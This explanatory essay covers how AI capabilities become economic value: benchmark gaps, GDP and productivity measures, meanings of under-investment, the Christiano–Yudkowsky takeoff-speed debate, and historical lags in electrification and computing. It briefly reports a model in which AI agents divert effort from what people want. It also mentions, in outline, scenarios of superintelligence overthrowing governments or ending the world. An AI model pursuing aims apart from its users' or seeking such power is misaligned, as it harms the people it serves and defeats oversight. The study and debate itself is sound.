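# How quickly AI capabilities become economic value, and whether AI investment is too low

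## From capability to economic value, and three meanings of under-investment

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce text, computer code and images on request. Newer versions also work as agents, carrying out jobs of many steps with little supervision. Their abilities have grown quickly, and so has investment in them. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* puts capital expenditure by the five largest hyperscalers (technology companies that run data centres on a vast scale) at roughly $380 billion in 2025 and estimates $755 billion for 2026. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and the chips in them, though some of these companies' capex is unrelated to AI. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking was 1.4% of US GDP in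 the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share.

Economists, AI researchers and investors disagree about how soon new AI capabilities turn into revenue, productivity and output, and about whether the world spends too little or too much on building them. Some of the disagreement comes from unclear terms. A capability is something an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for paid work. Economic value is the benefit that people and firms get from using the system, and company revenue and measured output each capture only part of it. "Under-investment" is more ambiguous, because people use it for at least three claims that do not imply one another.

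### From a passed test to the national accounts

SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a well-known test of the ability to fix bugs in software. It uses 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source projects. The AI system receives a report and the project's code and writes a repair, and a program then checks whether the repaired code passes a set of tests. Even this score is an imprecise measure of the ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after the group upgraded the software and limits within which the models worked. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that programmers wrote many of the tests to check one particular repair, so a different, correct repair can fail.

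A repair can pass the automatic test and still be rejected by the project it was written for. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, studied this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had previously accepted, and rejected about a third of them, which gives some idea of how noisy such judgements are. After adjusting for this noise, METR still found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI repairs that had passed the test. Some were untidy, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to comments as a human developer would, so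 METR does not treat the result as a limit on what AI can do. It is better read as a measure of the gap between passing a test and producing work that a project would accept.

Reliability is the other reason for that distance. METR also estimates "time horizons", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs for it, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and only about 70 minutes at 80%. Both figures have wide error margins, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the method gives little information about how long a task the strongest systems can now complete. The gap between the two figures matters more here than their level, because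 a firm that wants to hand over work without checking all of it has to go by the 80% figure or a stricter one.

Next, somebody has to build a product. A bug-fixing agent needs access to the firm's code, permission to change it, and a way to undo its mistakes. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve note, separates two costs. One is the fixed cost of fitting the system into a firm's software and procedures, which is often high and hard for outsiders to observe. The other is the cost of inference, or running the model each time it is used. Computing power has become much cheaper, but the memory chips that large models need have become a bottleneck. A model can therefore be good enough to fix a minor bug but too expensive to be worth using.

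Customers then have to buy the product and use it. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, and the share answering yes is rising. But a firm can answer yes whether one employee used AI to tidy up an email or a whole department relies on AI agents, and Soto and colleagues cite other surveys in which use remains shallow even where adoption is broad.

Working habits can delay the gains from a tool for longer than its purchase does. Suppose that writing the repair takes two of the ten days between a customer's complaint and the corrected release. A tool that halves the writing time saves one day in ten, or nothing if the extra repairs pile up waiting for review. To gain more, the firm has to change how it reviews, tests and releases software. Economists use the term complementary investment for spending on such changes, which includes training, data, new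 software and reorganisation. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households, including these changes. Even after these changes, the saved hours raise output only if the programmers use them to produce something else that customers want.

The last step is recording the gain in the national statistics, which can miss it even when it is real. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the US accounts, and its *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact* explains that they have no line for AI, so researchers have to use indirect methods. Soto and colleagues list several reasons why the gain is hard to see. It may appear in the industries that use AI rather than in the one that sells it. In services, statisticians often infer output from revenue, so a fall in price can look like a fall in output. They may also attribute efficiency gains to extra equipment.

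The opposite error is to treat growth from building AI infrastructure as evidence of value from using AI. Building a data centre counts towards GDP, minus the value of imported chips and servers, long before anyone knows whether it will produce anything useful.

### One tool, five numbers

Five measures come up often in this debate. Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for example the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added across a country, which equals the value of the final goods and services produced there. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, the usual measure of economy-wide efficiency. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most users would pay for a product and what they do pay.

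An invented example shows how much these can differ. A company sells a bug-fixing tool in a small country with a GDP of $10 billion. Its sales start near zero in January, reach $10 million in December, and total $60 million for the year, with $48 million from firms and $12 million from households that program as a hobby. The company pays a local data centre $35 million for computing power and spends the remaining $25 million on wages and profit. The business customers produce an extra $80 million of software with the same staff and machines as before, and sell it to the public. A million households use the tool, most of them for free, and would be willing to pay an average of $150 a year each for it. For simplicity, the example assumes that the people and machines at the tool company and the data centre had been idle and that nothing else in the economy changes.

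| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | December sales of $10m × 12 | $120m |
| The company's value added | $60m sales − $35m computing | $25m |
| Rise in GDP | $12m household spending on the tool + $80m extra software | $92m, or 0.92% |
| Rise in TFP | $92m − $60m of newly employed labour and capital | $32m, or 0.32% |
| Consumer surplus from the tool | $150m value to households − $12m paid | $138m |

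Small changes to the example affect some measures but not others. If the data centre were abroad, GDP would rise by only $57 million, while annualised revenue would stay at $120 million. Alternatively, if the business customers cut $80 million worth of working hours instead of producing more, GDP would rise by only the $12 million that households spend, but TFP would rise as much as before. Someone who calls the tool a $120 million business and someone who can barely find it in the productivity figures may therefore agree about the tool itself.

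The gap between revenue and consumer surplus also appears in real data. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. People who give up a tool also stop paying for it, so the smallest sum they would accept measures their surplus. The average was $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users in the United States. Worldwide revenue from such tools was about $14 billion in 2025, excluding sales to businesses.

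The $172 billion estimate could be too high or too low. Half of the users would have accepted about $11, so the average depends heavily on a minority who value the tools very highly. The estimate also relies on survey answers, and people do not always act as they say they will. However, 12% of respondents refused even $500, and the calculation ignores any value above that sum. Cutting the estimate by three quarters would still leave it at three times the revenue figure. An update on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page puts the surplus at $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, while the average valuation had fallen slightly.

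### Three meanings of "too little"

To call investment too low is to compare it with something, and people who say it about AI often leave the comparison out.

They may mean the level that would earn investors the most. In this sense, spending is too low if another dollar would earn its investor more than it costs, after allowing for risk. That depends on future sales. *The economics of AI scale*, by the asset manager PIMCO, gives a hypothetical example in which 4.9 billion monthly users pay $20 a month, bringing the industry about $1.2 trillion a year, or some 4% of US GDP. Whether customers would pay that much depends on what AI does for them. The hyperscalers' capex shows that their managers expect large returns, but it doesn't yet show that the investments will be profitable.

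Under-investment can also mean investing less than would be best for society, counting gains and losses to everybody. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that Epoch AI's economic model puts the optimal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion. Total labour income worldwide is about $50 trillion a year. In the model, which is set out in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a benevolent planner chooses investment to maximise the present value of people's consumption. The $25 trillion is therefore not a forecast of what investors could earn. Part of the gap between that figure and actual spending reflects investors' uncertainty rather than benefits they fail to capture, because the planner in the basic version knows in advance how automation will unfold and real investors do not.

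Markets can also invest more in AI than is best for society. In the model in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), AI companies overinvest if the profit they take from rivals outweighs the benefit to customers, although the simplest version of the model points to underinvestment. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), extra capacity leads AI agents to divert more of their effort from what people want, and under certain conditions a slightly smaller build-out leaves people better off.

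The third meaning, neglectedness, is that spending is small compared with what it will be once more people believe in the technology. This is a prediction about other people's future behaviour, and it can be true whether or not a dollar spent today would be well spent.

Each claim can hold without the others. Suppose that a translation system would cost $100 million to build and would be worth $300 million to its users, but its maker could collect only $80 million from them. Investors would be right not to fund it, even though society would benefit from it. A trading system that also costs $100 million might earn its owner $150 million, all of it at the expense of other traders. The investor would profit from building it, but everyone else would be better off without it. Early in a bubble, spending is small compared with what investors will soon put in, but it may already exceed both what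 they will ever get back and what society will gain. Similarly, the bankruptcy of a data-centre company would be evidence about investors' returns but almost no evidence about social benefit.

### The main views

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. Collis, one of the economists behind the consumer-surplus estimates, compares three: 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year from the economist Daron Acemoglu, 0.5 from the economist Tyler Cowen and 1.5 from Goldman Sachs. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, the sharpest disagreements are about how many tasks AI can do, how fast firms adopt it and how much complementary investment it needs.

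On speed, one camp expects AI to earn trillions of dollars before it transforms the economy, with earnings rising fairly smoothly. An opposing camp thinks the economic effects could stay modest until shortly before the arrival of a system that changes everything at once. Others expect adoption to take years or decades however good the systems become, because organisations change slowly. Acemoglu expects the total gain to be small, with AI raising total factor productivity by less than 0.66% over ten years.

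Some think the world spends too little on AI, mainly because so much of the benefit goes to people other than the investors. Others think it spends too much, because revenue will not cover the cost of the data centres or because competition pushes companies to build more than is useful. The neglectedness argument is that a field with little funding can advance in jumps once money arrives.

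## Will AI earn trillions before it transforms the economy? Christiano against Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both expect AI to end ordinary economic growth, but they disagree about how much money it will make first. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He expects general AI systems, which can do many kinds of work, to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before ordinary growth ends. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has been warning about advanced AI for more than twenty years, thinks they could earn far less, because he expects large effects only from a system that can bypass the existing economy.

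"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from modest economic effects to transforming the economy. Christiano calls his view "slow takeoff", a confusing name because it means that weaker systems have already changed the world by the time the strongest ones appear. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this at length, starting from Yudkowsky's comments on Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky objected to the claim that slow takeoff brings large effects "sooner", which is true only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. Counted from today, people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects later than Yudkowsky does.

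### The doubling test

In his essay, Christiano proposes a test to distinguish slow takeoff from fast. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. According to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles roughly every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore require growth more than six times today's rate. Yudkowsky was willing to argue that no four-year doubling will come first, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within days counts as the one-year doubling. But he complained that the wording didn't convey his real view, and he said that caring about GDP felt "pretty alien" to him.

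The historical record mostly supports Christiano. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for cases in which world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. It found none since then, even during the industrial revolution. Output estimates for those early millennia are very rough, so the two exceptions may not mean much. But no earlier technology could take over the work of inventing the next one, which is why Yudkowsky expects the pattern to break.

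The test is also easier to pass than it sounds. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple model in which AI can replace human work perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output is one unit and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output grows from one unit to three, taking the total from two to four. Four years before that growth began, AI was producing almost nothing, so the total had already risen from about one unit to two, and ordinary growth in human output completes the four-year doubling.

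If human output grows by 3% a year, growth in the total runs at roughly 6%, 10%, 23% and 52% before it hits 100%. That is a slow takeoff. Faster growth in AI output turns the same model into a fast one:

| Yearly growth in AI output | Rise in total output over the four years before the first one-year doubling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 119% | Slow takeoff |
| Fourfold | 67% | Fast takeoff |
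| Tenfold | 26% | Fast takeoff |

The dividing line is growth of slightly more than threefold a year. So, at least in this model, much of what sounds like a dispute about the nature of intelligence is about whether AI's contribution triples or quadruples each year near the end.

### Why Christiano expects the money to come first

Christiano argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so people build it earlier. A slightly worse version of a world-changing machine should still be worth a great deal. He expects an AI that could make the economy grow by 50% a year to arrive years before one that could make it grow by 100%.

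Christiano argued that if somebody can raise a given sum to train a system able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable for somebody else to spend half as much on a system that merely transformed it, and to collect the profits in the meantime. The same reasoning applies to each earlier system, which implies a long series of profitable products, each attracting the investment for its successor. He told Yudkowsky that he expected trillions of dollars of investment by the late stages, mostly in the hope of future profit, and probably trillions in revenue as well.

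Heavy investment should also make progress steadier. Christiano grants that a field can jump when few people work on it, but he expects many people to be working on AI by then, with the easy improvements already made. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. Most of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure goes on buildings and chips, so it isn't directly comparable. It is growing very fast, but the growth is closer to a doubling than to the jump he described.

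Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. In a later published conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he imagined AI's output doubling about every year while humans drive the research, then in six months and then three once AI takes over. AI would take over when it was about as fast as the humans, because there would be no reason to wait until it was a thousand times faster. By then, he guessed, computing hardware, software and the research behind them would make up 10–20% of GDP.

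### Yudkowsky's economy of closed doors

Yudkowsky can accept that weaker systems come first, but he denies that they must be worth nearly as much as the stronger ones that follow. His example is a self-driving car that copes with 99% of road situations, which he called "economically almost worthless". Such a car would be extremely valuable in new, fenced cities where it shared the roads only with cars of the same kind, but nobody builds those cities. The gap between METR's 50% and 80% time horizons shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time are shorter than those it can complete half the time.

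Yudkowsky also saw the law as an obstacle. People can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and spend the remaining time getting permission to sell it. A perfect translation system wouldn't open borders to migrants or let a company hire abroad, because language isn't the main barrier. In his view, added cleverness makes money only when there is enough of it to get past the bureaucracy. A slightly better version of e-gold, an early digital currency that ran into legal trouble, would have failed, whereas Bitcoin got around the regulators. He expected the company that ends the world to have technology good enough for a true self-driving car, but to end the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

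The car example is slightly out of date, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. But they operate inside mapped service areas, which are a modest version of the fence.

Yudkowsky has no more faith in investors. In September 2021 share prices were swinging over Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property developer whose troubles he had been reading about for weeks. Markets had also been late to react to Covid and to the American mortgage crisis. If traders missed things like that despite low barriers to entry and plenty of money at stake, he saw no reason to assume that somebody would fund every profitable precursor to advanced AI as soon as it became possible. Christiano pointed out that the market had drifted down by 2.5% over the previous two weeks and had then lost another 1.5%, which isn't much of a shock. That makes Evergrande a weak example,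 but Yudkowsky's broader worry doesn't depend on it. In his discussion with Christiano, he said that a trillion dollars could go into AI while the decisive system grew out of an odd prototype elsewhere, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did.

It is hard for GDP to jump suddenly, because the slowest parts of the economy limit the rest. Suppose people want two kinds of goods in equal amounts, and both cost the same to produce. If AI makes one kind ten times cheaper and doesn't affect the other, people can have about 1.8 times as much of both. If AI makes the first kind ten thousand times cheaper, they can have about 2 times as much. The second cost reduction is a thousand times larger, but it raises output by only about 10 percent more. Yudkowsky therefore expects world output to stay close to its trend until an AI can build its own factories, or something better than factories, without relying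 on the existing economy.

This friction explains why AI's economic effects might be small beforehand, but not why they would suddenly become huge. Without a jump in ability, friction would only make AI spread through the economy slowly, over decades. Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff therefore also requires a threshold in ability, which he thinks exists. He compares it to the threshold in a nuclear pile, where the reaction fizzles if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones and runs away if each produces 1.001. He also points to chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet.

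Christiano argues that small changes could make a chimpanzee much better at technology because evolution hadn't been selecting for that ability, whereas AI companies constantly look for usefulness and will pick up any easy improvement they find. That seems right, and it makes the comparison with chimpanzees a poor guide to how fast AI must improve, but it doesn't rule out a threshold. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still proves that a small design change can open up a very wide range of abilities at once, whoever or whatever makes the change.

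### Chips instead of houses

Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied that Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries. Housing and medicine are heavily regulated and have little effect on how quickly anything else grows. Cotra pointed to work that needs no license and is invisible to customers, such as hardware and software research, manufacturing, and shipping logistics. Google was already using machine learning to distribute work among its own AI chips, and programmers were beginning to use AI to write routine code. Christiano added solar panels, robots, mining equipment and power lines to the list. He found it hard to believe that every government would forbid its factories to use AI, though some might.

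This is a good answer to the claim that AI has nowhere to go, but it gives less reason to expect that the economy will pass the doubling test. Yudkowsky imagined a world in which making computing hardware accounted for 2.5% of output. If only that sector grew, it would have to become 41 times as large to double total output, which over four years means growing about two and a half times every year. A chip boom can therefore make AI companies extremely rich long before it doubles world output. Christiano's forecast requires the boom to spread into factories, energy and the rest of the physical economy, which takes longer.

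Yudkowsky conceded that if chipmaking really absorbed a lot of AI labour, with no human bottleneck left, that would be a more substantial part of a takeoff than he usually pictures. But he and Christiano disagreed about how much it would matter. Yudkowsky guessed that doubling the world's computing hardware might bring advanced AI three months closer, while Christiano guessed about a year.

The current build-out fits Cotra and Christiano's account in one respect, since data centres and chips have attracted large investments that no regulator has stopped. But they also predicted that AI itself would do work that raises the output of chip designers and factories, and we can't tell from the amount invested in AI whether it has.

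### Turning revenue into odds

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something to bet on, and one candidate was Codex, OpenAI's new programming model. Christiano guessed that its value would climb quickly to some starting point below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if large numbers of programmers adopted it within two. He also worried that competition might hold down revenue from such tools even as they became more useful, leaving more of their value to users as consumer surplus.

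On Christiano's curve, five doublings from $10 million would bring AI coding revenue to $320 million. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. $320 million is about a third of one percent of that, and AI coding as a whole plainly earns far more. Christiano was right that coding tools would earn substantial revenue before takeoff, but he greatly underestimated how quickly that would happen.

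Christiano returned to the question in 2023 with a calculation. He guessed that general systems based on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would earn about $1 billion that year. On the slow view, revenue passes through every level up to tens of trillions of dollars, so reaching $1 billion was certain. The fast view is vaguer, because explosive growth could begin when AI is earning almost nothing or when it is earning trillions. Christiano represented this vagueness by spreading the probability for the revenue at which explosive growth begins evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between $10 million and $10 trillion a year.

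That range covers six factors of ten, and growth from $10 million to $1 billion covers two of them. Under the fast view, there was therefore a one-third chance that takeoff would begin before revenue reached $1 billion, and a two-thirds chance that revenue would get there without takeoff. Under the slow view, revenue was certain to get there without takeoff. Dividing 1 by 2/3 gives a ratio of 3 to 2 in favour of slow takeoff. At $100 billion, revenue has grown by four of the six factors, the chance of getting that far without takeoff under the fast view is one third, and the ratio is 3 to 1. In general, if R is yearly revenue in dollars, the ratio is 6 ÷ (13 − log₁₀ R).

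Given the figure for July 2026, someone who started at even odds should now put 75% on slow takeoff. The choice of which companies to include in the total makes little difference, since a total of $200 billion would give 78%. The starting estimate matters more. Someone who was 90% sure of fast takeoff, odds of 9 to 1, comes down to 3 to 1 and still thinks fast takeoff is 75% likely. A reader who had already moved to 60% on slow takeoff because of the 2023 figure should now move only from 60% to 75%, since the 3 to 1 odds for slow takeoff include the earlier 3 to 2.

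Some people in the discussion thought evidence of this size was hardly worth scolding anyone over. Christiano disagreed, because it takes only ten twofold changes in the odds to go from 99.9% confidence to 50%, so a person who dismisses one every few years will never change their mind.

Christiano admitted that revenue is a rough measure for this purpose. A company that uses its own AI for research records no revenue from it, so he thought that spending on AI might be a more reliable guide. The argument also inherently favors the slow view, because until explosive growth starts, every extra dollar of revenue counts for that view and nothing can count for the fast one. Christiano compared this to a disagreement between Alice, who says that the world will end at a fixed time, and Bob, who says that it could end at any moment before then. Each uneventful day makes Bob's view less likely, as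 the view itself implies. The comparison is fair, but it means that we should expect the probability of a slow takeoff to rise even just before a fast one.

### Does fast takeoff predict anything about revenue?

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected to the whole procedure. He expects a fast takeoff but doesn't think today's large language models are early versions of the system that will cause it. He compared using his theory to predict those models' revenue to using the law of conservation of energy to predict the half-life of tritium. The law doesn't determine the half-life, and it would be wrong to infer that it makes every half-life equally likely. To forecast language-model revenue, Byrnes would look at what the models do and how large the markets are.

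Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed does imply something about ordinary AI. If ordinary AI transforms the world before Byrnes's special kind arrives, then takeoff was slow, whatever the special kind does later. So in his view, anyone who predicts a fast takeoff must think there is a ceiling on what ordinary AI will earn first. He allowed one exception, for someone who expects the special kind so soon that ordinary AI has no time to grow. Otherwise, he wanted to know where the ceiling was, and why ordinary AI could earn $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

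Byrnes suggested that language models might level off at about the importance of the internet or the car, which would be "ridiculously impactful by everyday standards" and still consistent with his view. He also thought that anyone sensible would have expected at least $1 billion, since translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry and tourists had been using bad machine translation since the 1990s. Both sides would have made that forecast, so it can't count in favour of either. He said the controversial part of Christiano's view was that AI would reach something like $100 trillion.

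Both of them have a point, and changing the range can account for both. Christiano was willing to raise the top to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. If the bottom also rises to $1 billion, to account for Byrnes's point about translation, the range spans five factors of ten. Reaching $100 billion covers two of them, and the evidence then favours slow takeoff by only 5 to 3. Each calculation in the table starts from even odds.

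| Range assumed for revenue before a fast takeoff | Probability of slow takeoff at $100 billion | At $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 75% | 86% |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 70% | 78% |
| $1 billion to $100 trillion | 63% | 71% |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 50% | 50% |

Someone who always expected ordinary AI to earn at least a trillion dollars, as in the bottom row, has learned nothing from revenue so far. Christiano finds that view suspiciously convenient, which it would be for someone who adopted it only now. He has a stronger case against Yudkowsky than against Byrnes. When Christiano described a world with trillions of dollars of AI investment and probably trillions in revenue before the end, Yudkowsky said that it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. So Yudkowsky does have a ceiling somewhere in the trillions, well above $100 billion.

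Yudkowsky had also said that if he had to bet on a jump in AI income, he would bet on a lightly regulated business such as coding tools or romantic chatbots. AI companies now mostly sell chatbots and coding tools, so their sales are only weak evidence against his claim that regulation keeps AI out of the rest of the economy. Large AI earnings from construction, drug approval or transport would be much stronger evidence against it.

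The deeper disagreement with Byrnes is about whether language models can keep inventing new ideas and building on them without going astray. He wrote in 2023 that he thought they couldn't, and so expected systems based on them to end up mainly assisting skilled people rather than replacing them. If he is right, there is a divide between the tasks these systems can do and the tasks they can't, however much they earn from the first kind. Christiano complained that people who believe in the divide seldom say in advance which tasks lie beyond it, and that each year of new uses makes it harder to take on trust. Tests of what the models can do are more direct evidence on this question than sales figures.

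### What they have said since 2025

One piece of evidence about AI capabilities favours Yudkowsky. In late 2021 Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 below 4%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. They treated an early gold as evidence for Yudkowsky's view and a large rise in GDP as evidence for Christiano's. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Christiano had said that such a result might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3 in favour of a fast takeoff.

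That result and the revenue result, which favors slow takeoff by 3 to 1, combine to give odds of 9 to 7 for slow takeoff. A person who began at even odds would now give slow takeoff a 56% chance, or 42% using the range from $1 billion to $100 trillion. The exact percentages aren't reliable, since they rest on one man's off-the-cuff estimate and a range picked for illustration. But they suggest that rapid revenue growth and even more surprising growth in ability, taken together, have done little to settle which view is right.

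Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to *Paul Christiano*, a November 2026 interview (Patel, 2026). He has recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself. In Mowshowitz's summary, Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if the companies go as fast as they can, and calls for a pause in work on better algorithms until security and alignment catch up (*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026).

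That one-in-three case is hard to reconcile with tens of trillions of dollars in earlier revenue. Growing tenfold from the July 2026 level would bring OpenAI and Anthropic to about $1 trillion in a year. The doubling test looks even worse for Christiano, because a superintelligence in 2027 would arrive before the four-year run-up had begun. In the simple model above, AI accounts for a little over 1% of world output when the run-up starts. The two companies' revenue is about 0.1% of world output and, tripling each year, would take more than two years to reach that share. The test could still come out Christiano's way if such a system took several years to speed up the physical economy. He also never ruled out a fast takeoff. Alexander reported that he gave it about a one-third chance even during the original debate.

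Yudkowsky's side still focuses on what AI can do. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote for MIRI, that systems with human-level generality will probably lead quickly to superintelligence. They point to Go, where AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within about a year. The example supports the idea of a threshold in ability, but it doesn't address the economic half of the old argument, because a Go program needs no regulatory approval or customers.

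In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposes measuring AI's impact by the pace of physical technology instead of economic output. She writes that many people now expect AI to match human intellectual work within a few years but to take much longer to change the physical world, and she regards this as the main remaining disagreement about risk. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who improve batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. Her measure is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that those fields would then make in each calendar year. An AI industry could earn $10 trillion from office work and leave that number at one. It could also earn very little and raise the number to twenty, in which case Yudkowsky would have been right that AI would not earn trillions before transforming the world,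 and economic data would have given almost no warning.

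## The view that adoption takes years or decades

Many economists and historians expect the longest delay to come after an AI system already works, because firms need years to learn how to organise themselves around it. On this view, a wide gap between what AI can do and what it adds to output is normal for a young technology, and we can't infer from the gap how large its eventual effect will be.

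### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of such a delay. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000) measures the delay from 1881, when Edison introduced central power stations. At the end of the 1880s, electric motors still made up well under 0.5% of the power capacity of American factories. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it did not pass half until about 1920. Devine (1983) puts it at 78% in 1929, 45 years after motors first drove machines in a factory.

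Even the factories that switched to electricity early gained little at first. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran down to the machines. Early electrified factories mostly kept the shafts and belts. In this system, called group drive, an electric motor turned one section of shafting, which drove a group of machines. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, note that owners often just added motors to the equipment they already had. They saved some energy, but the building, the layout and the daily routine stayed the same.

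The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Factories no longer needed walls strong enough to support overhead shafts, so firms could put up lighter, single-story buildings. They could place machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the plant without doubling back. They could also alter one department without shutting down the rest. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

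The owners who waited had good reasons. Their old plants still worked, and replacing them just to save energy would have lost money. Electricity became much cheaper only after 1914–17, when large regional power companies took over from small local generators. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build new plants, which they could design around unit drive.

Employers in the 1920s had a strong reason to reorganise, whatever powered their machines, because labour had become more expensive. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. But David and Wright also found that output per unit of capital rose more in the industries that electrified more, which is hard to explain by wages alone.

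Britain electrified later and faster than the United States. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. British firms could copy designs that American firms had spent decades working out. So a good part of the 40-year lag was time spent discovering how to use electricity, which later adopters largely avoided.

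David also points out that a new cost-cutting method gives productivity growth its biggest boost after half of production has switched to it. The share of factories using the method usually rises fastest around the halfway mark. But each further switch takes the same amount off an average cost that has already fallen, so it lowers that cost by a larger percentage.

### Computers and the productivity paradox

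In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the productivity paradox. American total factor productivity grew by about 1.45% a year between 1929 and 1966, but by only 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989, as computers spread through offices and factories.

Some economists blamed the statistics, and others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers. Daniel Sichel argued that there weren't enough computers yet. Between 1987 and 1993 the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year and software by about 15%, but the income from them was only about 0.9% and 0.7% of GDP. Multiplying each growth rate by its income share and adding the results shows that they contributed about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth. That explains why computers did little to raise growth, but David points out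 that it doesn't explain why TFP growth had collapsed.

David argued that Solow had looked too early. In 1979 computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment. By 1990 the figure was 13.8%, and computerisation had gone about as far as the electrification of factories had shortly after 1900. Firms were also using computers in old ways. Many connected their new personal computers to a mainframe and used them as terminals, much as factory owners had connected electric motors to the old shafts. Firms used word processors to make documents look better, but the same people still wrote them for the same reasons.

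Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the microprocessor appeared. In *The AI Moment?*, Daly (2026) recalls how her colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which she now heads, visited factories at the time to look for the cause. They found managers asking how to redesign production with computers at its centre. Shops were using inventory systems to hold less stock, and trucking companies were using GPS to reduce empty return journeys.

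The table applies the measured lags to AI.

| Starting point | When gains became broad | Lag | Same lag from ChatGPT's release in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central power stations, 1881 | 1919–29 | About 40 years | About 2060 |
| Microprocessor, 1971 | Mid-1990s | About 25 years | Mid-2040s |
| Spread of unit drive, from the 1900s | 1920s | About 20 years | Early 2040s |

Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the starting date. Daly counts from the basic science, which makes electricity's lag nearly a century. AI research began in the middle of the twentieth century, so by her count most of a similar lag has already passed. ChatGPT seems the fairer match for Edison's power stations, since both offered the public a usable service. But David himself warned against using the past to predict a timetable, because the speed of adoption depends on decisions that firms and governments have yet to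 make.

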